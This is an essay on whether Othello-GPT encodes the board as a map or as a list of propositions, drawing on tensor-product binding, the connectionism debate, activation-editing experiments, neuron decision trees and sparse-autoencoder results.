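If Othello-GPT had separate parts for squares and states, one might take this as support for the list, because a role and its filler resemble a subject and a predicate. This reading fits Smolensky's description of a structure as "the conjunction of an unordered set of variable bindings". Adding the products serves as the "and", and a sum, like a conjunction, doesn't depend on the order of its items.

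But a seating chart also has recurring parts, and the three-way probe is close to Pratt's analysis of maps as markers paired with coordinates. One feature of the tensor product also fits sentences poorly. Smolensky notes that binding treats role and filler alike, whereas Camp holds that propositions combine their parts asymmetrically. Because binding is symmetric, we can look up either the state of D4 or the squares that are mine. In the worked example, multiplying each row of B by the vector for "mine" gives (5, 5), which is five times the vector for D4. On a full board, the result would be a sum of the vectors for all the squares that are mine. This sum closely resembles Casati and Varzi's atomic map stage, which consists of all the regions of one colour.

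Smolensky illustrates the method by representing the energy of a sound over time. He gives each moment a pattern of activity over a row of five units, peaking at that moment's place in the row, and gives each energy level a similar pattern over a column of four. Their product is a pattern over a grid, which peaks where the point would go on a graph of energy against time. Patterns for neighbouring moments overlap, so the order of time is built into the code. He adds that binding does not require this structure and works equally well with arbitrary patterns.

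A tensor product can therefore be map-like or list-like, depending on its role vectors. It resembles Smolensky's graph if the role vectors reproduce the arrangement of the squares, and a set of labelled facts if they are arbitrary.

### Are the parts really there?

There is a more basic objection to treating squares and states as parts of the code. In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that a neural network could explain the systematicity of thought only by implementing a language of thought. Smolensky offered tensor products as a counterexample, since they let a network have structured representations that are not sentences. Fodor and McLaughlin (1991) rejected this counterexample in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*.

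Fodor and McLaughlin's argument depends on the definition of a constituent. Aydede's *Language of Thought* reports that, on their account, one expression is a classical constituent of another only if it occurs whenever the other does. For example, nobody can write "D4 is mine" without writing "D4". In the worked example, however, the rows of B are (3, −1) and (1, 3), and neither D4's vector (1, 1) nor the vector (2, 1) for "mine" appears among them. Fodor and McLaughlin accused Smolensky of confusing a representation that has a structure with one that merely represents a structure. Their main worry was that if the parts are not there, they cannot affect anything, and no process can be sensitive to them.

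They also objected that a vector can be decomposed in more than one way. The same B equals (1, 0) ⊗ (3, −1) + (0, 1) ⊗ (1, 3), so it would also represent a position with different "squares" in different "states".

The core of Smolensky's reply is in his 1990 paper. As long as the role vectors are linearly independent, a network can recover every filler exactly, so superimposing the parts does not destroy them. The network also does not have to extract them one after another, as a conventional program would. In his view, the information a network processes often has a useful symbolic description, but the processing itself works on the whole pattern in parallel. Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, summarises Smolensky's later position as the view that mental representations are vectors that encode classical trees. Neither side persuaded the other,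 according to Smolensky's account in *Classicism, Connectionistm, and The Harmonic Mind*, a blog post about a conference session on his work.

Guarini (1996), in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, defends Smolensky's decomposition of representations into roles and fillers. A system that did not treat spaces as word boundaries could divide even "Jack loves Jill" into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill". Guarini argues that the right way to divide a representation depends on the mechanism that reads it, and Smolensky's network has separate units for roles and fillers and is wired to recover them. Guarini concludes that if the mind worked like this, the language of thought hypothesis would be false. Aydede draws the opposite conclusion from similar premises. He regards whether a network's vectors explicitly contain the parts as an implementation detail. In his view, a network has a language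 of thought if its representations have a combinatorial syntax and its processes respond to that syntax.

Guarini's defence does not work for the factors that Lee and colleagues found, because the mechanism that separates roles from fillers is part of the network in Smolensky's case, but in their study it is part of a probe added afterwards. There is good evidence that the model's representation of a whole fact, such as "D4 is mine", has causal effects, since changing the activations along its direction changes the model's moves. The tensor product edits don't show this for "D4" or "mine" alone, because each edit changes the state of particular squares.

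The attention heads provide some evidence that the model has common parts, at least before it works out the flips. A head that follows "my moves" multiplies the vector for each move by the same matrices, whatever the square, and the vector for a move to D4 is the same whoever plays it. Such a head's output for "I played D4" therefore combines something common to all my moves with something common to all moves to D4. It is not known whether this structure survives the later layers, which have to correct the owners of captured discs. If the finished board code still had a common part for "mine", damaging that part should disturb the readings for all 64 squares together, just as Evans's speaker loses ten sentences by forgetting one predicate.

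## What happens when the encoded board is edited

A probe can recover information that has no effect on the model's behaviour. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Someone with good enough equipment could work out the word from the ripples, but that wouldn't show that the pond represents it. They say mainstream theories of representation also require that the activations influence the model's behaviour in a way that suits the task, and that the model be able to misrepresent the thing in question. Researchers can test both conditions on Othello-GPT by editing the encoded board so that it no longer matches the game, then checking whether the model's moves fit the edited board.

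### Changing one square

In the usual experiment, researchers edit the residual stream at the latest move until a probe's output for one square changes, then compare the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board.

In the example, an edit made after C4 and C3 in the sample game changes D4 from white to black. Black is to move, so D4 changes from "theirs" to "mine". The table shows why each move is legal or illegal before and after the edit.

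| Black's move | With D4 white | With D4 black |
|---|---|---|
| C2 | legal: traps C3 against C4 | legal |
| E6 | legal: traps E5 against E4 | legal |
| F5 | legal: traps E5 against D5 | legal |
| D3 | legal: traps D4 against D5 | illegal: nothing to trap |
| B2 | illegal: three white discs, then an empty square | legal: traps C3 against D4 |
| F6 | illegal: three white discs, then an empty square | legal: traps E5 against D4 |

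The altered board has five legal moves, so the researchers take the model's five most probable moves and count two kinds of error: illegal moves on this list and legal moves missing from it. Each illegal move on the list takes the place of a legal one, so errors always come in pairs. If the edit had no effect, the list would contain the four moves that were legal before the edit and some fifth move. That would usually make four errors, since D3 and the fifth move are illegal on the altered board and B2 and F6 are missing from the list.

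### How closely the moves follow the edit

Li and colleagues made their edits with the nonlinear probe. They defined a loss L, which is large when the probe gives the desired state of the square a low probability, and repeatedly moved the stream vector in the direction that reduces L fastest:

**x**′ = **x** − *α* ∂L/∂**x**

Here *α* sets the size of each step. They edited the vector after layer 4 and again after every later layer, five times in all. Nanda and colleagues needed only one addition per layer, because they had a direction **d** for each square state:

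**x**′ = **x** + *α***d**

Each result in the table is an average over 1,000 test positions. The no-edit column compares the model's ordinary predictions with the legal moves on the altered board.

| Edit | Errors without the edit | Errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, disc changes owner (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Gradient, board unreachable by legal play (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
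| One vector, disc changes owner (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| One vector, disc erased (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| One vector, after move 30 (Nanda and colleagues) | 1.99 | 0.11 |

Because errors come in pairs, 0.12 errors amount to about one wrong move in every 17 edits, and 0.02 to one in every 100. Randomly disturbing the activations might make D3 less probable, but it would hardly ever raise the probability of exactly the moves that become legal on the altered board.

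The unreachable boards help address the worry, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats, that a nonlinear probe may itself have computed the board. If the probe had computed it from a stored list of moves, the gradient edits might work by changing that list into the moves of another game. But no legal game leads to the unreachable boards, and the edits worked at least as well on those boards as on reachable ones. The model can evidently apply the rules of Othello to positions that could never have occurred in its training games.

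Later experiments confirm the result under other conditions. Lee and colleagues edited several squares at once by adding the vectors for the separate edits, and errors stayed near zero. Their scoring was stricter in one respect, since it counted every move with a probability above 1% as a prediction and did not rely on the number of legal moves. But they also searched over ten strengths for each edit in each test position, which makes success easier than with one fixed strength. Edits through their tensor product factors did about as well.

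*MetaOthello* repeated the edits on models trained on pairs of games with different rules. In one variant, a player deletes outflanked discs instead of turning them over. Directions from ordinary Othello could edit the board in this variant nearly as well as the variant's own directions, although the two sets had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.67 (an angle of about 48 degrees). A successful edit therefore doesn't show that researchers have found the exact direction the model uses. It is also weak evidence about the angles between different squares' directions, which the layout test depends on.

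### Why some edits fail

An edit to a single layer often doesn't last. In one example, Li and colleagues changed the colour of C4 after layer 5, and a probe on the next layer's output read the original colour again. They repeated the edit after each layer, and in the later layers the model stopped reversing it. Nanda and colleagues also found that the predicted moves changed only when they edited enough layers.

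They suggest two explanations. Later layers may still be using information that earlier layers wrote before the edit, or the model may compensate for damage, as researchers have observed in other language models. Comparing runs with and without the edit would distinguish the two. The next layer should add roughly the same vector to the residual stream in both runs if the first explanation is right, but that vector should change in response to the edit if the model is compensating.

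In either case, the correct state could come from the vectors at earlier moves. The edits change only the vector at the latest move, so attention heads in the next layer can still read the earlier ones. Singh and colleagues found no second linear copy of a square's state at the same layer, but the model can apparently rebuild the state from other information.

Edits near the end of the model fail for a different reason. Hazineh and colleagues edited one layer at a time in their own eight-layer model. They took two possible moves at the same point in a game and edited the activations that followed one move to encode the board after the other. A successful edit should make the model's scores for the next move resemble those it would give after the other move. Averaged over 50 games, the edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. In the last two layers they had essentially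 no effect, although linear probes read the board almost perfectly there.

Li and colleagues had the same difficulty with late edits and concluded that the model has too little computation left to adapt to the new board. After the last layer, only the output matrix remains, and it scores each move with a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream. A move is legal if, on at least one line, an opponent's disc is next to the new disc and one of the player's own discs is at the far end. A weighted sum cannot check this, because meeting the two conditions on different lines can add as much to the score as meeting both on the same line. The model therefore has to compute the legal moves earlier, and editing the board after that has little effect.

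This may also explain the one-layer model of Hazineh and colleagues, which encodes the board but doesn't respond to edits. A probe can read the board only after the single layer has finished, and only the output matrix comes after that. The smallest model they tested, with one layer and one attention head, still chose legal moves about 95% of the time, so it presumably computes them alongside the board rather than from it. A model with four layers and one head per layer responded to edits much as the eight-layer model did.

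Larger language models show a similar pattern. In *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026), edits to a model that was following spatial instructions had the most effect in layers 14 to 18 and very little in the final layers. In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026), edits in layers 5 and 8 strongly changed the model's confidence when it had to tell numbers apart, but edits in layers 16 to 27, where the geometry of the code for numbers was clearest, had almost no effect.

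The second of these results complicates the evidence about layout in Othello. Beckmann and Queloz plotted the board from layer 7, and Lee and colleagues reported their main probe results for the same layer. If the models are comparable, this is the layer at which Hazineh and colleagues could no longer change the moves by editing the board. The grid may be equally clear in the middle layers, but someone needs to measure it there before treating it as something the model could use.

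The studies also differ on the second half of the game. Hazineh and colleagues suspect that the model then relies on simpler statistics, because their late-game edits had less effect. Nanda and colleagues found that the model often gets the legal moves right before it gets the whole board right, but their edits still cut the errors from 1.99 to 0.11. They edited many layers in each run rather than one, which may explain the difference. The model may also have a shortcut for late positions that a sufficiently thorough edit overrides.

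### Which squares matter for a move

Li and colleagues also used edits to find which squares a prediction depends on. For a given move, they changed the encoded state of each square in turn and recorded how far the move's probability fell. They then coloured the squares by the size of the fall to make what they call a latent saliency map.

In the position after C4 and C3, the map for D3 should highlight D4 and D5, the only discs whose change of owner would make D3 illegal. Other squares can still affect D3's probability. If E5 turned black, Black would have three legal moves instead of four, so a perfect model of random play would raise the probability of D3 from a quarter to a third. Hazineh and colleagues avoided this complication by recording the change in the move's score before the model converts scores into probabilities. In their example, edits that should make an illegal move legal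 raised its score, and edits that should make a legal move illegal lowered it.

Many more squares stood out for the model trained on championship games than for the one trained on random games. Li and colleagues think this makes sense because good players choose moves by looking at the whole board, while a model of random play only has to find the legal ones.

The maps can miss squares that matter. If a move would capture several discs in a row, only the disc next to the new one stands out, because changing the owner of a later disc only shortens the captured line. The maps can miss even more when a move captures along two lines. In the sample game, White's E3 captures D3 along the row and E4 down the column. Changing the owner of any one disc leaves at least one of these lines intact, so the map may highlight none of the four discs that make E3 legal. Editing the squares in pairs would reveal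 them.

The name "map" doesn't show what format the model uses. The researchers measure one number per square and arrange the numbers on a drawing of the board, which they could also do for a program that reads its position from a list.

### What each format predicts

The edits meet both of the further conditions for representation. They change the model's moves as the rules of Othello require, and the edited model misrepresents the board, since it chooses moves that suit a position other than the actual one. For the middle layers of a deep model, this is strong evidence that the model uses the encoded board. It is much weaker evidence about whether the encoding is a map or a list, since one square can change alone in either.

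The independence of the squares rules out one extreme kind of map. Suppose the model encoded ownership with the perfect grid described earlier, in which the direction for column *i* and row *j* is **m** + *i***a** + *j***b**. The directions for D4 and E5 would then add up to 2**m** + 9**a** + 9**b**, and so would those for E4 and D5. In the opening position, one player owns D4 and E5 and the other owns E4 and D5. If "theirs" is the opposite of "mine", the four contributions would cancel out, and the position would have the same code as the one with all the colours swapped. No later layer could distinguish the two. Each square must therefore have its own component in the code, and any board-like arrangement can only add to these components.

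The results of these edits also give a rough limit on how similar the directions for neighbouring squares can be. Suppose the model reads each square along a direction of length 1, with +1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs". Changing D4 from "theirs" to "mine" then means adding two units along its direction. If E4's direction has a cosine similarity of *c* with D4's, E4's reading rises by 2*c*, so a *c* above 0.5 would flip E4 from "theirs" to "mine" as well. Li and colleagues tried penalizing unwanted changes to other squares, but this did not clearly reduce the errors, so spillover doesn't seem to be a major problem. The limit is only rough because the model may read and write a square along different directions.

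The effects on distant moves don't favour a map over a list of propositions. In the worked example, changing D4 makes B2 and F6 legal, though both are two squares away and neither was edited. This resembles the automatic updating that Camp finds in maps, but that updating applies to the spatial relations among a map's parts, which don't change when D4 changes owner. The model has to work out the new legal moves, as would a program with a list of facts and a table of neighbours.

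The late edits are not evidence that the board is encoded as a list. After such an edit, a probe reads D4 as "mine", but the model still predicts D3, a move that is impossible on the edited board. Camp takes partial updates as a sign of sentences, but here the mismatch is between the board and a result that the model has already computed from it. Similarly, a navigator who has copied a route from a chart will keep to the old route if someone alters the chart afterwards.

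In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein cite the Othello edits as evidence that internal representations cause a model's behaviour. They cite other experiments, on language models' concepts of colour and direction, for the separate claim that the structure of such representations mirrors the structure of the world.

### Edits that could tell the formats apart

Nobody appears to have published the edit to Othello-GPT that the use test requires, which would rearrange the squares in the model's encoding without changing their states. Lee and colleagues measured how their square vectors are arranged but did not scramble or flatten that arrangement to see whether the model's moves changed.

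Exchanging the directions for D4 and H8 during a run isn't enough to distinguish a map from a list of propositions. The later layers will treat each square's disc as if it were on the other square, so the exchange is just another edit to the states of squares.

Removing the board-like arrangement of the squares' directions would be more informative. Researchers could split each square's direction into a part that varies smoothly with its row and column and a remainder specific to that square. They could then subtract the smooth part from the residual stream and check that a probe can still read every square from what is left. If the predicted moves stayed the same, the model would not be using the arrangement to predict them, which would be strong evidence against a map of this kind. If the moves changed, the result would be ambiguous. The model might be using the relations among the squares,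 or the smooth part might just help identify each square, as a street name helps identify a house in a list of addresses.

Studies of other networks have made comparable changes. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses interventions to test whether robot-controlling models rely on the geometry of their activations. *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (2026) transforms the activations of image networks to change either the angle between two parts of the code or their overlap, while keeping the other roughly constant. More overlap made quantities harder to decode. A similar test on Othello-GPT would have to measure whether the model's own moves are legal, because a newly trained decoder can adapt to an arrangement that the model never uses.

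Researchers could resolve the ambiguous case by scrambling the shared parts among the squares, retraining only the later layers, and measuring how well and how quickly those layers recover. As a control, they would rotate the whole code and retrain the same way. Both changes make the old weights useless, but a rotation preserves every angle between directions and so leaves the arrangement intact. If the later layers look up neighbours in a table, they should recover about equally well from either change, but if they rely on the arrangement, they should do worse after the scrambling.

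*MetaOthello* trained a model on ordinary Othello and on a version with the same rules but scrambled move tokens, so that the token for one square stood for another. A single rotation of the residual stream turned the code for an ordinary game into one from which the model correctly predicted moves in the scrambled version. This worked at every layer except the last. The code for the board is evidently much the same in both games apart from a rotation. Because the rotation preserved all the angles, the experiment could not test whether the model needs them.

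The closest existing test of map against list concerns family trees and similar relations. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) asked whether language models place people in an overall coordinate system or store separate links between pairs. In one prompt, Alice has a daughter, Beth, and Beth has a daughter, Carol. The second prompt is the same except that Beth is Alice's mother. The researchers ran a model on both prompts and copied the activations for the statement about Carol from the second run into the first. If those activations gave Carol's place in the whole family, the model should still treat her as Alice's sister. If they held only her link to Beth, the model should treat her as Alice's granddaughter.

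Across 11 models and 14 kinds of relation, the answers mostly matched separate links, although they sometimes shifted towards the coordinate system, especially with family trees. Another edit produced what Qin and colleagues call a false memory. The edited models still named Beth as Alice's daughter, but gave Daisy as Beth's mother. No single family tree can contain both facts. This is Camp's partial update in a trained network. It shows that edits can produce evidence about format when the relations themselves can be changed.

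The method doesn't transfer directly, because the prompts state new relationships each time, while the squares of an Othello board always have the same neighbours. Researchers would probably have to edit Othello-GPT's weights instead. They could look for an edit that stops the model from treating E4 as the square to the right of D4, then test whether it still treats D4 as the square to the left of E4 and E5 as the square to the right of D5. If only the first relation broke, the model would be storing neighbours as separate facts. If the model used a shared arrangement in which each square had a place, moving E4 should disturb its relations in every direction.

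## How the model's own features and neurons use the board

Edits to Othello-GPT's encoded board show that its moves depend on that encoding, but changing a single square has the same effect whether the board is encoded as a map or a list. The layers that read the squares can help distinguish the two, because they should treat adjacency and lines in a general way if they use a map, but may have a separate rule for every square and pattern if they use a list.

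### One rule and its shifted copies

One rule is that D6 is legal if it is empty, D5 is theirs and D4 is mine. The same rule shifted one column to the right covers E6, E5 and E4, which is why Black can play E6 after C4 and C3 in the sample game. The rule has 44 copies, one for each playable square with two squares above it. Across all eight directions and every possible length, 960 different lines can make a move legal, an average of 16 for each of the 60 playable squares.

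A program could find these moves in at least three ways:

| Design | How it checks D6 | How it checks E6 |
|---|---|---|
| Array | starts at D6's place and moves up one place at a time | same routine, starting at E6's place |
| Labelled facts with a neighbour table | looks up the square above D6, then the square above that | same routine, starting with the label E6 |
| Rulebook | applies a rule that names D6, D5 and D4 | applies another rule that names E6, E5 and E4 |

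The first two programs need only one routine for the whole board. Since one of them uses a list, showing that the model handles all lines in the same way would not prove that it uses a map. The rulebook has no routine for finding neighbours, and adjacency appears only in which squares each rule names. If Othello-GPT works like the rulebook, its encoding does not need a board-like layout.

A single neuron can implement one entry in the rulebook. Let *e* be 1 if D6 is empty, *t* be 1 if D5 is theirs and *m* be 1 if D4 is mine, and let each be 0 otherwise. The neuron computes

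ReLU(*e* + *t* + *m* − 2)

This is 1 if all three conditions hold and 0 otherwise. When the neuron is active, it adds to the residual stream a fixed vector that makes D6 more probable. It could not promote E6 separately, because it would add the same vector in both cases and so promote both moves.

The architecture therefore pushes the model towards a rulebook. Convolutional networks apply the same weights at every place in an image. A transformer's MLP layer applies the same weights at every move of the game, but nothing makes it reuse them for different squares. Othello-GPT has 2,048 neurons per layer, which is more than enough for 960 separate lines.

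### Rules that decision trees recover

Singh and colleagues, who carried out the erasure experiment on the board code, also searched the model's neurons for such rules. They used decision trees, which predict a value by asking a series of yes-or-no questions. The questions could be about the state of any square, the latest move or the discs it flipped, which makes 320 possible facts. For each neuron, they trained a tree on 6,000 games to predict the neuron's activity from the answers to at most four questions. They collected the paths through the tree that led to high activity. Each path is a set of conditions joined by "and", and the neuron's full description joins the paths with "or".

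In layer 5 (numbering from 0 to 7), the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons, or 45%. Their software can find the neurons that respond to a given pattern, such as "C0 is blank AND D1 is theirs AND E2 is mine", which describes three squares on a diagonal in their labelling. *othello gpt 1* (2025), a blog post about a smaller model trained on a 6×6 board, describes a neuron that responds to a pattern of the same form. It is strongly active when F2 is empty, F3 is theirs and F4 is mine, and its output promotes F2 as a legal move.

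The 45% probably understates how many neurons follow rules. A line that captures *n* discs involves *n* + 2 conditions: an empty square, *n* discs that are theirs and one that is mine. Four questions are therefore enough to describe a capture of two discs but not of three. Singh and colleagues mention that their trees may miss rules with five conditions. Other neurons may contribute to computations shared across many neurons, which no rule for a single neuron would describe.

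The trees also predicted activity better than a weighted sum of a few board facts did, as one would expect if the neurons respond to combinations of facts. When Singh and colleagues replaced the rule-like neurons with the outputs of their trees, the model still predicted legal moves accurately. Removing those neurons instead sharply reduced accuracy, especially in layers 5 and 6.

They also tested individual patterns. For each of the 60 squares, they chose two three-square lines that make a move there legal, one diagonal and one along a row or column. They took one line as the target, switched off the neurons whose trees matched it, and measured the move's probability in positions where only that line was present. As a control, they did the same in positions where only the other line was present.

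| Squares | Effect on the move's probability | Target line | Control line |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 | average fall, in percentage points | 5.7 | 3.1 |
| All 60 | cases falling below 10% of the original | 28.7% | 9.4% |
| All 60 | cases falling below 1% of the original | 5.8% | 1.5% |
| Outer 48 | average fall, in percentage points | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| Outer 48 | cases falling below 10% of the original | 34.4% | 7.9% |
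| Outer 48 | cases falling below 1% of the original | 7.7% | 0.8% |

The damage was clearly greater on the target line, so the neurons do roughly what their trees describe. But even on the outer squares, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability in about two thirds of cases. The rulebook therefore explains only part of what the model does, and Singh and colleagues conclude that they are missing other mechanisms.

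### The bag of heuristics

This study extended work by Lin and colleagues (2024), who argued that Othello-GPT had learned a "bag of heuristics", meaning many separate rules of thumb. Singh and colleagues report that Lin's team found neurons in layers 4 to 6 that respond to the patterns that make particular moves legal, and confirmed through interventions that these neurons help predict those moves. Lin's team also found rules in earlier layers that help the model work out the board state.

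*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, a working note behind this analysis, traces one of the early rules. If the latest move was A4, and neither B4 nor C4 is empty, a neuron in layer 1 pushes the readings for B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". A neuron in layer 0 blocks the rule if nobody has played B4 yet. Three attention heads supply that neuron with information about earlier moves.

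The rule omits the real game's requirement that the same player have another disc at the far end of the line. In 37 of the 50 games examined, B4 and C4 were indeed both "theirs" after the move. In six games one of them was empty, and the neuron stayed inactive. In the remaining seven, at least one was "mine", and the neuron pushed the reading the wrong way. The model still reached the right answer, but in six of those seven games it took until layer 3 or 4.

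In one position where the rule works, the note estimates that it explains only 20–25% of the change in C4's reading between two layers. Two other neurons that respond to the same move contribute more. The note acknowledges that the idea that many such rules together account for the whole board is a conjecture.

Rough rules suit a transformer because it computes the boards for all moves in parallel, so a layer can't use the board it computes for move 20 to work out the board for move 21. *othello gpt 1* calculates that updating one move at a time would take 31 layers in the 6×6 game, yet its eight-layer model has worked out most of the board after about five. The early layers therefore have to estimate the board from incomplete information, and later layers correct the errors.

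These early rules show how the model computes its board representation, but whether that representation is a map or a list depends on how later layers use it. A messy set of rules could still produce a good map. The pattern neurons in layers 4 to 6 are more relevant because they are among the components that use the representation.

"Bag" may also exaggerate the disorder, because separate detectors can be part of a simple overall scheme. A short program could loop over every square and direction and check each line. If a computer ran all those checks at once, an observer would find 960 separate detectors and no loop. Whether Othello-GPT has such a scheme depends on whether its detectors have anything in common besides their purpose.

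### Shared machinery or separate rules?

Singh and colleagues found that lines leading to the same square share some neurons. Switching off the neurons for one line also reduced the move's probability when only the control line was present, by about half as much on average. A neuron whose tree joins several lines with "or" would have this effect. The results were weaker for the 12 squares around the centre, and they took this as a sign that neurons there share more of their behaviour. But sharing among the lines to D6 does not show that D6 and E6 share any mechanism.

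In the 6×6 model, by contrast, *othello gpt 1* found an attention head in the third layer that seems to serve a single square, D5. The head attends to the move D5 if someone has played it, and otherwise to the start of the game, and it writes whether D5 is empty. The first layer already computes which squares are empty, so a general mechanism for tracking the board would have little need for this head, and the post could not explain why the model has it.

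There is also evidence that a signal of illegality has a similar direction across squares. Cao and colleagues trained a single linear probe on activations after legal and illegal moves to every square. Given one move of each kind, the probe would rank them correctly about 94% of the time. This signal appears only after the move, so the model cannot use it to predict that move. It may only reflect that the game has become unlike any in the training data.

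Maar's *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (2025) describes the capture of discs with rules that specify a final square, a direction and the number of discs to flip. These rules describe the whole board compactly, but a researcher's use of them doesn't show that the model's neurons share parts. Singh and colleagues credit Maar with finding global "flip" circuits that carry changes of ownership across moves, which their own trees cannot capture. These circuits are a plausible place to look for any part of the model that might handle the board in a general way.

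A variation on the ablation experiment could answer the question more directly. Researchers could switch off the neurons for the line D6–D5–D4 and measure the effect on the model's prediction of E6 when E5 and E4 make it legal. Singh and colleagues used a different line to the same square as their control, whereas this experiment would use the same kind of line to a different square. The ablation should also impair the prediction of E6 if the two moves rely on a shared mechanism, but leave it largely unaffected if the model learned the rules one by one.

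If the rules turn out to be separate, that would count against a map whose layout the model uses, because a neuron that reads D6, D5 and D4 needs only three directions, not the relations among them. The model's knowledge of adjacency would be stored in thousands of weights. But separate detectors alone would not rule out a map. Different cells in the visual cortex detect similar edges in different parts of the visual field, and neuroscientists still regard the area as containing a map because neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring places.

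Separate rules would not fit a language of thought particularly well either. In a language, a single rule can apply to many sentences because of their form, such as "for any three squares in line, if the first is empty, the second is theirs and the third is mine, the first is legal". A neuron tied to D6, D5 and D4 has no variable for "any three squares". It responds to three complete facts, and it would work equally well if "D5 is theirs" and "E5 is theirs" had no part in common. The separate rules are a list of propositions in the weak sense that they involve separate facts, but they lack the generality that makes a language powerful.

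Shared machinery would be harder to interpret, because it could occur with either the array or the labelled facts. Researchers would then have to find out whether the shared part relies on the arrangement of the squares or on a table of neighbours.

### Features found without labels

Probes and decision trees both start from facts that researchers choose in advance. Sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into features, avoid this at the training stage. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, by Karvonen and colleagues, trained more than 500 of them on Othello-GPT and as many on a chess model of the same design. An autoencoder approximates each stream vector as

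**x** ≈ *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + … + **b**

Each **d** is a feature's direction, each *f* is how active the feature is, and **b** is a constant vector. The autoencoders had 4,096 or 8,192 features for a stream of 512 numbers. A standard autoencoder learns by reducing two quantities, which *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025) writes as

loss = (size of the error)² + *λ*(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

The second term penalises activity, which pushes the autoencoder to describe each position with few features. *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The autoencoder is trained without any labels for the state of the board.

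Karvonen and colleagues then compared the features with the true board in two ways. *Coverage* measures how well single features match single facts. It takes the F1 score of the best-matching feature for each fact, such as "D4 is mine", and averages these scores. *Reconstruction* uses all the features together. When a feature is active, it adds to a reconstructed board any fact that has been true at least 95% of the time that feature was active, then scores the result. Neither score counts empty squares.

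| Method | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, random model | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Autoencoder, trained model | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Linear probe | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Together the features recover most of the board, but few correspond neatly to one square. Karvonen and colleagues explain that many features represent configurations of pieces, such as a white pawn on e4 with a white knight on f3. When active, such a feature reliably indicates the knight, but it misses positions where the knight is on f3 and the pawn is elsewhere. It therefore helps reconstruction much more than coverage.

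Cao and colleagues have since found that the Othello evaluation software divides by 192 facts, even though only 128 remain when empty squares are excluded, so coverage cannot exceed 128/192, or 0.667. If this also affected the earlier score of 0.52, the corrected figure would be 0.78. The linear probe's 0.99 is above the 0.667 limit, so the two scores may not be on the same scale. In that case, single-square features could be more common than the table suggests.

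In an early and much less successful attempt, Huben and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders and found "only 9/180 board state features" in Othello-GPT. Cao and colleagues compared eight types of autoencoder, adjusted to have similar numbers of active features, and their reconstruction scores still ranged from 0.46 to 0.94. How the code divides into features evidently depends a great deal on the tool.

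The penalty can create configurations that the model does not use as units. Suppose the model encodes two facts along perpendicular directions **d**₁ and **d**₂, each of length 1, and both facts hold with strength 1. Two separate features would have a total activity of 1 + 1 = 2. One feature pointing along **d**₁ + **d**₂ can represent the same vector with an activity of √2, or about 1.41, so if the two facts often occur together, the combined feature reduces the penalty. The configurations are therefore weak evidence that the model groups those squares.

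Autoencoders also cannot show that the code is a list, because their design forces them to describe every position as a sum of separate features. Lee and colleagues extend their "bag of linear directions" objection to these methods and ask whether some features might reflect interactions between components, such as a square and its state.

A few of the chess features are more relevant to the question of generality. One responds when a rook threatens a queen. Another responds to moves that answer a diagonal check by creating a pin, in which a piece cannot move without exposing its king. Both work wherever the pieces are, which resembles the general treatment of lines that the rulebook lacks.

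But these features seem to be exceptions, and Karvonen and colleagues identified them by inspecting positions in which they were highly active. Across all positions, the best single feature for "there is a pin" had an F1 score of only 0.33, and even a linear probe reached just 0.67. A general feature could also combine the outputs of many local detectors, in which case the model would still rely on local rules.

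### A direction for flipped discs

Othello-GPT also encodes information that an ordinary board diagram leaves out, such as which discs the latest move flipped. A diagram can't show this because the same position can arise with or without a flip on a given square. Nanda and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect these flips, and its F1 score rose from 75 at the first of eight readings to 97 at the sixth.

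To test whether the model uses this information, Nanda and colleagues picked a disc that the latest move had flipped and subtracted the "flipped" direction for its square. The disc is "theirs" for the player about to move, but would be "mine" without the flip. If the edit undoes the flip, the model's predicted moves should match the legal moves on a board where that disc is "mine". By this standard, the predictions averaged 0.486 errors with the edit and 1.686 without it.

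The edit removed 71% of the errors, so the direction affects the model's moves. But part of the effect may come from ownership. Every flipped disc is "theirs", so the probe for "flipped" may have learned a direction that partly overlaps with "theirs", and subtracting it would push the disc directly towards "mine". Maar made the flipped direction perpendicular to the one for "yours". Repeating the edit with such a direction would separate the two effects.

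Other evidence suggests that flips feed into the encoded board. Singh and colleagues found that, of the four neurons whose trees best matched "G2 was flipped", two wrote "G2 is theirs" to the stream and the other two did something else related to G2. Cao and colleagues compared 1,000 pairs of legal moves, each from a single position, where one move flipped exactly one disc and the other left that disc alone. The probe's score for "mine" minus its score for "theirs" on that square differed by about 14 between the two moves, which multiplies the odds by more than a million.

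An extra entry for flips is compatible with either a list or a map. A list can have "D4 was flipped this turn" next to "D4 is theirs", and maps can also mark events. Some newspaper chess diagrams highlight the last move, and weather maps show the movement of fronts. Camp's restriction on what maps can express does not exclude flips, since each flip has a location. The finding rules out only a code that records just the current state of each square.

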